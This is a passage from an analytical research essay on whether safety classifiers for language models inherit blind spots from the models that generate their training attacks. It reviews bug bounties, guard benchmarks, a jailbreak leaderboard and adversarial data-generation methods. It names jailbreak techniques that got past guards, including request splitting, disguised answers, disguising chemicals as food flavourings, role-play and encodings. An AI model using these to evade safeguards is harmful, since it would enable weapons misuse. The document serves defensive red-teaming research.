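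| Training attacks | Ordinary images | Own one-step attack | Worst attack from outside classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Its own | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Its own and those made on two fixed classifiers | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Its own and those made on three fixed classifiers | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Testing the second version only on its own attacks would have made it seem much safer than it was. Adding the fixed classifiers lowered the highest error rate on outside attacks, though it slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Using three fixed classifiers instead of two hardly helped. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from separating the attacks from the model being trained, and that greater diversity added little. One of the fixed classifiers was an ordinary Inception v3, so the attacks didn't have to come from a different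 design. The new versions were still vulnerable to stronger attacks by someone with access to their weights.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that existing one-step training produced models that only appeared robust, while training on attacks with many steps worked better but required a lot of computation. It proposes changes to the training objective that make one-step training work.

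The lesson about testing applies to language models, because attacks from a guard's own generator can hide its gaps in the same way. The mechanism could also apply if developers trained one model to write and resist attacks at the same time, using an objective that didn't reward strong attacks.

In most guard pipelines, the generator stays fixed while the guard trains, so the guard can't make the attacks easier. In this respect, these pipelines already have the separation that Tramèr and colleagues recommend, even if the generator and guard belong to the same model family.

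The attacks also differ more deeply in how they arise. The image attack uses the classifier's own gradient to target that classifier's weaknesses. On the untrained Inception v3, its own attack caused an error rate of 69.6%, while the same attack computed on any of the other four classifiers caused at most 43.8%. The model's own attacks were the most dangerous until training weakened them, whereas the inherited blind spot argument depends on the opposite being true of language models. A language model writes attacks from patterns in text and has no comparable access to its own weaknesses. Labelling differs too, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog keeps its label, while a new jailbreak may need to be judged afresh. The image precedent is therefore no guide to mislabelled attacks, for which the evidence from language models is strongest.

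### Recognising an attack and inventing one

A guard only has to recognise attacks, which may be easier than writing them. If so, it could catch attacks that its generator would never have written. Goel and colleagues note that oversight by models has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one. They add that similarity between models could still matter on such tasks, because a judge may favour the style of models like itself, and the advantage in training may be larger when the models differ.

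Anthropic's tests give this reply some support. Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the data augmentation for their chemical-weapons guards, including some entirely new jailbreaks. The guarded system blocked about 95% of attacks held out in this way, compared with 14% for the same model without guards. The guards had evidently learned to recognize attacks beyond the kinds used in training. Still, the same research team chose both the training transformations and the test attacks, so it may have overlooked the same kinds of attack in both.

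Recognising an attack can be easier than inventing it, but this helps more with some attacks than others. An elaborate story around a plain request takes effort to invent, but the request is still easy to spot. Disguises can reverse this, as when some attackers called chemicals food flavourings, which takes no skill but can be very hard to see through. And when a labelling model misjudges an attack, its ability to recognise attacks can't correct the error, because that ability is what failed.

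A generator may have much more information about its predecessors' weaknesses than about its own. Jailbreaks that researchers publish end up in its training data, but most of them concern earlier models, and the data can't include reports of jailbreaks discovered after the generator's release. Developers can add newer jailbreaks to its prompt. With both sources, a generator is unlikely to miss every attack that works on it.

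## What outside attackers and outside tests have found

People who had no part in making a guard can test it with attacks that don't come from the model that wrote its training attacks. These may include types that the model seldom wrote. The largest published tests of this kind were run on Anthropic's guards.

### The first bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the guards at least three times. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

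Participants had to find one strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question, and the answer passed if it scored at least half as high. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. For most of the programme, they learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more.

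None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six across several reports.

The best reports mostly relied on rewording a question until it sounded innocent, or on getting very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the guards. That is probably right for the long answers. The rewordings are harder to dismiss, because a blind spot would let through harmful questions that sound innocent. But many of the rewordings had also lost the original meaning. When the researchers graded a random tenth of the programme's queries, even a helpful-only model without a guard gave a passing answer to only about 16%.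 A model with ordinary refusal training did so for 14%, falling to 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well.

A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A guard that recognised no attacks and refused 44% of requests at random would let all ten questions through only about 0.3% of the time (0.56^10). This is only an illustration, since real refusals aren't random and attackers can try again. But a guard that blocks a large share of all text about chemistry and biology will block many attacks it never learned to recognise. Its blind spots may become visible only when the developer relaxes the threshold enough for ordinary users.

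Sharma and colleagues built a new version that refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and let through even fewer of the participants' queries, but the participants had not written those queries to beat it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first system had produced one universal jailbreak, presumably the one from the public demo of February 2025.

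### Held-out attacks from the guard's own makers

The guards for chemical weapons blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques held out from training. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, so over-refusal can't explain much of that success. How much we can conclude from this about unfamiliar attacks depends on where the attempts came from.

Anthropic's researchers assembled the jailbreak attempts by combining elements from three sources: published jailbreaks, Anthropic's own red teaming of earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewording by a language model. All the attempts targeted the same ten questions, and some of the held-out ones were designed specifically to get past classifiers.

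The test therefore can't measure how the guards handle attacks that neither their makers nor the published literature had thought of.

Language models also helped decide which attempts entered the test. The researchers kept an attempt only if it got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, as judged by other models. This excluded attempts whose disguise the helpful-only model couldn't follow, and those whose answers the judges didn't recognize as harmful. The filter makes sense as quality control, but it may remove some of the attacks most relevant to inherited blind spots.

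The 95% is less impressive than it seems for two more reasons. Sharma and colleagues chose the guards' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, which appears to include the held-out attempts. The effect is probably small, since they had only two thresholds to set. The output classifiers also did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones, though one would expect them to do worse. The researchers point out that a jailbreak can be new to the input classifier while the answer it produces is not new to the output classifier. They also suspect that the held-out jailbreaks more often damaged the protected model's answers, which made those answers look suspicious.

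The input classifiers provide a better test of generalisation. They did worse on held-out attempts than on familiar ones, but the gap was smaller for larger classifiers. This fits the idea that a guard can use what it learned in pretraining to recognise attacks missing from its training set.

### Attacks that got past the later guards

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had found two kinds of attack that evaded guards of this design. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and the other disguises the answer so that the output classifier misses it.

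The guards' developers had anticipated disguised answers. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt, and in their instructions to it they warned that a food recipe might stand for a weapon. So the guard had a gap in a type of attack that its developers had named and trained it to block. The generator may have written too few examples of this type, or examples that were too similar, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

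Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems in bug bounties. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals of production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
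| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Unlike the prototype, all four systems refused very little ordinary traffic. But the comparison between them is weak because it rests on few vulnerabilities. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, the second would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The three later systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the first, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. These estimates assume that the discoveries were independent, which they may not have been.

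The time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the first system let attackers get answers to all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each. The second system had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find. The two systems protected different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

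This first repair expanded the guard's input but added no new types of training attack. It also used a larger model than the old output classifier to read the answers, so the expanded input may not explain all of the improvement.

Several things changed at once with the later systems, including the models behind the classifiers and the rules of the bounty. Participants now received sample questions with the grading criteria, and the highest reward rose to $35,000, which, if anything, should have helped the attackers. They still found only one high-risk vulnerability in the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. It took 30 hours to find and was not a universal jailbreak.

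According to a footnote about the third system, no participant in the bounty found one jailbreak that got the system to answer every question as fully as an unguarded model. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. A low count from a bounty is therefore weak evidence about what experts could do. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend regular human red teaming because developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases.

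Other outside testers have had similar success. *State of Jailbreaks* describes two years of work by Davies and his team with most of the leading AI companies. The team jailbroke every frontier system it tested, although better safeguards had made this much harder. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported critical vulnerabilities in the misuse safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It then worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks. Published reports may also undercount failures. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find.

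None of these failures can be traced to a generator, because the testers attacked whole systems, which can fail for many other reasons. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found bugs in their infrastructure that worked as jailbreaks. In the first bug bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a flaw that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

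### Different errors from the same training data

If gaps in the training data caused every miss, guards trained on the same data should tend to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues' probe allows a rough test of this. It learned from about a quarter of the exchanges used to train the other classifiers, but it reads the protected model's internal activations instead of the text.

The researchers compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. They ranked the exchanges by how harmful each guard rated them and measured how closely the rankings matched. The two separate classifiers' rankings matched each other more closely than the probe's ranking matched the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also let fewer attacks through than either did alone,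 while combining the two separate classifiers helped only a little.

So another guard with the same kind of training data could detect at least some of the attacks that the first guard missed. The data contained enough information to detect those attacks, but the first guard didn't learn it. A developer who saw only the first guard's misses might have blamed the generator and written thousands of new attacks, when a different kind of guard would have caught the missed ones.

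The comparison measures how closely the guards' rankings agree, which doesn't show how many misses they share. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it. Equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier, so this probably made little difference. Attacks that all the guards miss could still reflect a gap in the data, and those attacks matter most for the argument about inherited blind spots.

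### Public and new prompts

Anthropic's guards have been tested unusually heavily. For guards that anyone can download, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is the most relevant comparison. Young ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports that all nine guards in the comparison did worse on the new prompts.

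These scores are hard to compare because the two sets mix harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it misses attacks equally often in both. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts and caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones.

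The last two columns of the table give estimates, based on Young's totals, of how many *harmful* prompts each guard caught in each set. The estimates are ranges because the totals don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard got right.

| Guard | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
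| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
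| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest guards still do far worse on the new attacks, so the problem is real for them. Two others start with much lower detection rates, which fall by around half. The remaining four change little or not at all. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy seems to come entirely from the different mixture of prompts.

Young names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the guard that generalises best, but its steady score across the two sets is weak evidence of how well it recognises new attacks. It got about half of the harmful prompts wrong, but it labelled only 12.5% of them as safe. In most of its other errors, it apparently gave no clear verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

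Young suspects that large drops come from contamination, meaning that some guards saw the public prompts, or close copies of them, during training. A contaminated guard would have an inflated score on the public set even if its generator had covered attack types very well. Young notes that the results can't prove contamination, because the guards might instead have learned the style of public prompts, or the new prompts might be harder.

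The new prompts look harder than the public ones. More than half of them present a request as business or as academic research, while many of the public ones are openly harmful requests. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 96.8% on the business prompts and 76.6% on the research prompts, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard public test. Young wrote the new prompts for this study and acknowledges that they may favour attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

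Some of the new prompts are also debatable as attacks. One published example is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering. Many developers would want a guard to allow it. The labellers agreed closely with each other, but a guard trained under a different policy could reasonably classify such prompts differently, and some of its "misses" would reflect a different definition of harm.

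The guards' errors also overlap. At least seven of the ten guards failed on each of 291 prompts, most of them role-play jailbreaks or requests framed as research. If guards with these error rates failed independently, there would have been about 140 such prompts. Some attacks are harder than others for any guard, which could explain much of the difference. Still, a user who combined several of these guards would get less protection than their separate scores suggest.

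Young's comparison is limited as evidence about generators, mainly because the finished guards differ in base model, policy, labels and training data all at once. Role-play jailbreaks are also among the best-known attacks and are common in public prompts, so it's unlikely that all the guards missed them because no generator had produced any.

### A test of documented techniques

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, compares the safeguards of complete AI systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques included role-play, false claims of authority, encodings and unfinished documents for the model to complete. The researchers adapted most of them because AI companies tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

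They then combined the techniques, which could be put together in more than 100 million ways even with restrictions on what could go together. They tested four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
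|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Grok's and Gemini's safeguards failed against documented attacks that, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), other companies already defend against. These failures can be explained without any theory about the models that write training attacks. A developer could fix much of the problem by training on a list of known techniques.

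The zeros are good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can withstand many common attacks, but they don't show whether blind spots remain. FAR.AI could test only techniques it knew about, and most of those it used were already public. The test would almost certainly not include an attack type that no developer had thought of and no generator had produced. Timm and colleagues state that meeting their standard does not guarantee a secure model, and FAR.AI held back some attacks.

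The zeros also don't rule out successes among the documented techniques. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is still 0.3%. If the sample represented the possible combinations evenly, there could be up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations, though most would presumably be close variants.

The leaderboard also excludes methods that repeatedly query the target and adjust the attack in response. Such methods can find weaknesses that nobody has described, because they only require feedback on which attempts succeed. The experts who broke Anthropic's intermediate guard also used automated tools, although Cunningham and colleagues don't say which kind.

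Timm and colleagues found that experts discovered far more universal jailbreaks than random search did, but mostly in the same places. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the two approaches' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. The researchers conclude that expertise improved attacks on known weak points instead of revealing new kinds of vulnerability. However, the experts built their attacks from the same 67 techniques, so they had little chance to reveal a new kind, and the result is limited evidence that few weaknesses remain undiscovered.

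The test covers whole systems, so it can't show how much a guard contributed. Refusal training, input and output filters, and monitoring of a model's reasoning may all have helped. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could use their method to generate millions of attacks as data for improving safeguards. This would probably make the systems safer against documented techniques, but a good score on those techniques would then be even weaker evidence of safety against unfamiliar ones.

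### An experiment that would isolate the generator

None of these tests varied only the generator. To find out whether the choice of generator matters, a researcher could train several copies of one guard on equal amounts of data, each with attacks from a different generator, and test them all on attacks that none of those generators wrote.

The copies would need the same base model, harmless examples, topics and instructions to the generator. They would also need the same labelling model, or labels checked by people, because otherwise a labelling error could look like a gap in the generator's coverage. The researcher would then set each guard's threshold so that all refused the same share of ordinary traffic. Without this, a guard could seem better at catching attacks only because it refused more of everything.

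The test attacks should come from people and from models unrelated to the generators, and people should sort them by type. An overall score wouldn't be enough to identify inherited weaknesses, because one generator might write clearer examples than another and so improve its guard on every type.

The most informative result would be a crossover. Suppose the researcher tests two generators, A and B, and finds some attack types that fool A but not B and others that fool B but not A. If guards inherit their generators' weaknesses, the guard trained on A's attacks should do relatively badly on the types that fool A, and the other guard on the types that fool B. For example:

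| Guard trained on attacks from | Misses on types that fool only A | Misses on types that fool only B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 30% | 15% |
| Generator B | 15% | 30% |

If both guards missed 30% of the first group and 15% of the second, the first group would be harder for this kind of guard, whichever generator wrote the training data. If both guards missed a type of attack that works on both generators, the experiment would not show whether the guards shared a blind spot or the attack was hard for any guard. Adding a guard trained on human-written examples of that type would help distinguish the two.

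A crossover would show that the generator mattered. The researcher should also count how often each generator wrote each type of attack, to check whether coverage was the reason. If types are missing, adding them to the training data should close the gap. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be the labels or the guard itself.

This comparison would take a fairly large test set. Distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 30% one by the usual statistical standards takes about 300 attacks of each type per guard, or somewhat fewer if both guards face the same attacks. Training each guard several times would also help, because two guards can differ by chance even when trained on identical data.

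No published study appears to have run the full experiment. *HarmAug* (2024), which presents a method for training small guards to imitate a larger one, comes closest. It compared the effects of adding harmful instructions from six language models, including models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, to a small guard's training data. Instructions from the smallest model, Google's Gemma-1.1-2b-it, improved the guard most on a measure of how well it separates harmful from harmless examples across all thresholds.

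This suggests that the choice of generator can matter and that a larger one isn't necessarily better. But the generators wrote plain harmful instructions, so the result is more about topics and wording than jailbreaks. The generators also differed in how often they produced a harmful instruction when asked, which could explain some of the difference in results. And an overall improvement doesn't show whether each guard missed the attacks that fool its own generator.

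Other studies have varied different parts of the process. *Fence* trained the same two small models on data from its complete pipeline and on data from a single pass through the generator, which tests the value of the extra steps with the generator unchanged. A guard trained with 74 generators has scores on test sets from other sources, but those scores are more relevant to the effect of mixing generators than to what any one of them leaves out. Failures found in live traffic, like those found through bug bounties, show that a gap exists but not what caused it.

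*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) varied the datasets used to train guards that detect misbehaviour by AI models. For each test set, it compared two ways of adding six other datasets to the training data. The first gave six guards a different additional dataset each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The second gave all six datasets to a single guard. The single guard reliably caught more scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but did no better or even worse on some other test sets. More varied training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a guard will generalise, which is a reason to measure a new generator's effect on each attack type separately.

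*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), a study outside safety research, used a design that could be adapted for guards. The classifier judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. It and the generator both started from Llama-2-7B, so they might be expected to share weaknesses. The experiment compared original and synthetic training sets of equal size, with 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, and varied how much original data the classifier had already seen. It used only one generator. Repeating it with attacks, a second generator from another model family and a test set from neither generator would come close to the missing experiment.

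## Pushing one generator to write less typical attacks

The easiest way to fill gaps in a guard's training data is to keep the same generator and change how the developer uses it, which requires no second model, human attackers or logs of real conversations. This can't add attack types that the generator is unable to write, but the probability q_k that it writes a given type depends heavily on the prompt. The developer can change the prompt or train the generator on feedback about which attacks succeed.

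### Grids of topics and styles

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, made a model fill a grid. One side lists ten risk categories, such as fraud, and the other lists ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the search improves them as follows:

1. A program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
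2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new topic and once for the new style.
3. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt that led to the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues choose the grid cell for each new prompt before the rewriting model produces it, because the model might otherwise generate few or no prompts in entire categories. A style that would appear once in ten thousand of a generator's attempts therefore gets a tenth of the grid. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on Llama 2-chat 7B.

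A full grid can still contain a lot of repetition. The categories overlap, and the program doesn't check that a prompt has the style assigned to its cell. Without the filter in step 3, the search reused effective prompts across many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues measured this repetition with self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as prompts share more of their wording. The filter lowered self-BLEU from 0.79 to 0.42, but it also lowered the success rate from 99% to 92%. Self-BLEU only compares wording, so it doesn't measure how many attack types the grid contained.

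The researchers used the prompts to train the protected model, not a guard, but one of their results also matters for guards. They trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts, and the success rate of 300 others from the same search fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. A developer who tested only on the 300 prompts from the first search would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

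Even the 39% covers only the ten styles that the researchers listed. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later version, keeps many prompts in each cell, but it too uses a grid of predefined risk categories and attack styles.

### Asking for several attacks at once

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy for typicality bias, doesn't need a list of techniques. The developer asks for several candidates in one reply, each with a probability, and then draws from them at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A generator asked for a single attack will usually give a typical one, but a list has room for less typical ones too. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, and they needn't match q_k, so a guard developer might do better to ignore them and keep every candidate.

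Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* also used its questions with known answers to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, verbalized sampling lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 93% to 87% but raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 92% to 94%. With a different prompt, it raised GPT-4o's coverage from 76% to 78% and Llama's from 83% to 89%. Much of the benefit probably comes from asking for a list. These were factual questions, and results might differ for attacks.

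### Revising the prompt over several passes

The pipeline in *Fence* improves the generator's prompt automatically. The generator starts from a description of what the guard should block and a few real, harmless queries. A second model receives one real query and one synthetic query, labels which is which, and outputs an explanation. An optimiser uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt so that the next batch is harder to tell from real queries. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the optimiser predicts little further improvement.

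The researchers trained one guard on data from the full pipeline and another on the same amount of data from a single pass, then tested both on real queries labelled by people. They reported macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. The F1 score for harmful items combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard catches. On prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions, macro F1 was 0.92 with the full pipeline and 0.86 with a single pass. On off-topic questions, it was 0.66 with the full pipeline and 0.45 with a single pass.

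The off-topic scores imply that the guard trained on single-pass data caught about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries. The other guard caught about 22, although it also blocked roughly 25 of the 154 acceptable queries. This is a large improvement, but the test set is small.

The pipeline is also designed to make attacks more realistic rather than to cover more types of attack. Every real query in the loop was harmless and every synthetic one was an attack, so the feedback pushed the attacks to resemble bank users' ordinary queries. This should help when the generator writes a type of attack clumsily, but it does little to push the generator toward new types. The researchers don't report how varied the attacks were.

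### Rewarding attacks that the guard misses

A developer can also use the guard's own errors as feedback. The generator writes examples that are supposed to be harmful or harmless, and the guard classifies them. The reward for each example is

reward = −log(probability that the guard gives to the intended label)

The reward is about 0.01 when the guard gives the intended label a 99% probability and about 4.6 when it gives the label 1%. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce high-reward examples, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. The developer retrains the guard on the new examples and repeats the process.

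Rewarding the generator for attacks that the guard misses can expose weaknesses that the generator could not have named. Suppose a guard tends to miss harmful requests written as meeting minutes. The generator might not mention minutes if a developer asked it for the guard's weak points. But if a few of its attacks happen to take that form and the guard misses them, the reward will make the form more common, even though neither the developer nor the generator can explain why it works.

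The results so far are less encouraging than the idea. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) built a guard with 300 million parameters and used an uncensored model with 7 billion as the generator. Their first method used no reward. They trained the guard on three cleaned public datasets, measured its error on each training example, and discarded the 20% with the largest errors as likely mistakes. They then fine-tuned the generator on the remaining examples with above-average error and used it to write 10,000 new examples for the guard.

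Next, they trained the generator with the guard's error as the reward. An example counted as good only if the guard's error on it was above the average for its batch. The table shows how guards trained in each way did on ToxicChat, a test set of prompts from real users. The last column, AUPR, measures how well a guard ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones across all thresholds.

| Data for the guard | F1 | AUPR |
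|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With examples from the rewarded generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round of rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator helped the guard rank examples better but lowered its F1, perhaps because the guard needed a new threshold. The reward brought no further improvement. After a second round, the guard was worse on both measures than before it was trained on any of the new examples.

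Ilin and colleagues found one reason when they read the generated texts. The generator had started to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. One supposedly safe prompt was a request for ways to manipulate people into thinking something is happening. A guard that flags this request is arguably right, but the reward counts its answer as an error because the intended label is "safe". Retraining on such examples teaches the guard the wrong answer.

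For the other three test sets, Ilin and colleagues report results only for the fine-tuned generator. The guard's F1 rose from 0.595 to 0.615 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, from 0.839 to 0.874 on HarmBench and from 0.818 to 0.848 on WildGuard. An earlier guard scored 0.814 on the OpenAI dataset, and they suspect that theirs did so much worse because their training datasets lacked some of the categories of harm in OpenAI's. If so, a generator fine-tuned on hard examples from those training datasets did little to make up for the missing categories.

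Their largest gain on ToxicChat came from a separate experiment that did the opposite, keeping only synthetic examples whose embeddings were close to those of real ones. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77. The real examples also came from ToxicChat, which probably helped. A filter like this improves a guard's score on traffic that resembles the real examples, but it can also remove attack types that those examples don't include.

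### DuoGuard

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tie each generated example to one that already has a label. They trained a guard called DuoGuard, starting from about two million labelled texts in four languages. The generator writes eight new versions of a text in a chosen language, which are meant to keep the same label. The researchers add the versions that the guard misclassifies to the training data. They then train the generator to prefer these to the versions that the guard got right, and retrain the guard from scratch on the larger dataset. Some wrong labels can still get in, because a version that has lost its harmful meaning is still labelled harmful and counts as an error if the guard passes it.

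DuoGuard, with half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 74.9 out of 100 on six English test sets, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3. More than half of this difference came from one test set, RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and LlamaGuard scored 48.5. LlamaGuard did better on two of the others.

After the first round of the loop, scores for Spanish and German rose sharply. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the synthetic data from that round, so much of the gain may have come from filling a language gap that the developers already knew about. The main comparisons don't include a guard trained on texts from the same generator without the reward, so it's hard to tell how much the reward contributed.

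### Where feedback stops working

Deng and colleagues' theory shows how far a reward can move a generator. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of each text is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose β is 1, and the guard gives the correct label a 99% probability on common attacks but only 1% on a type that makes up one in a million. The reward makes the rare type about 99 times more common relative to the others. In a set of 100,000 attacks, the expected number of examples rises from 0.1 to about 10. A smaller β would raise it further, but no reward can raise a starting probability of zero.

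The reward can only act on attacks that the generator has written. If a type makes up one in a million of its attacks, a batch of 100,000 will probably contain none. Feedback therefore works best on types that are uncommon but still turn up in a batch.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the generator and guard reach an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing alone. Their interpretation that the guard then does its best to detect all possible harmful inputs is too strong, because the proof averages the guard's errors over texts from the generator. An attack type that the generator never writes has no weight in that average, however badly the guard handles it.

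Feedback also depends on knowing which of the guard's verdicts are wrong. A developer could have a judge model confirm that each attack is harmful before rewarding the generator for it, which would prevent the label switching that Ilin and colleagues found. But the judge might miss the same attacks as the guard. Suppose the guard misses 60% of one attack type and the judge recognises only 30% of it. If their errors are independent, 18% of these attacks earn a reward. If the judge also misses every attack that the guard misses, none do. Training will then push the generator towards a type that the guard misses only 5% of the time, as long as the judge recognises it.

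Ilin and colleagues describe a filter for generated data that has this problem. It drops examples labelled unsafe when a majority of models don't recognise them as unsafe, so it can discard well-disguised attacks.

Rewarded generators also tend to repeat whatever works. *PRISM* (2026) reports that on mathematics and programming problems, a model whose attempts become too similar earns its reward from variants of one solution and stops improving. Tava saw attacks narrow in a similar way, even though the defending model kept learning to refuse them. When Ilin and colleagues tried training methods with weaker constraints, their generator quickly collapsed, and the failed outputs they show are little more than repeated symbols.

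Retraining the guard should help, because an attack type stops earning rewards once the guard catches it. Developers can also watch for collapse by tracking the randomness of the output, the share of distinct phrases and the spread of rewards, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends. It treats a fall in all three as a sign of trouble. Guard developers would also need to count attack types.

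### Pushing attacks apart

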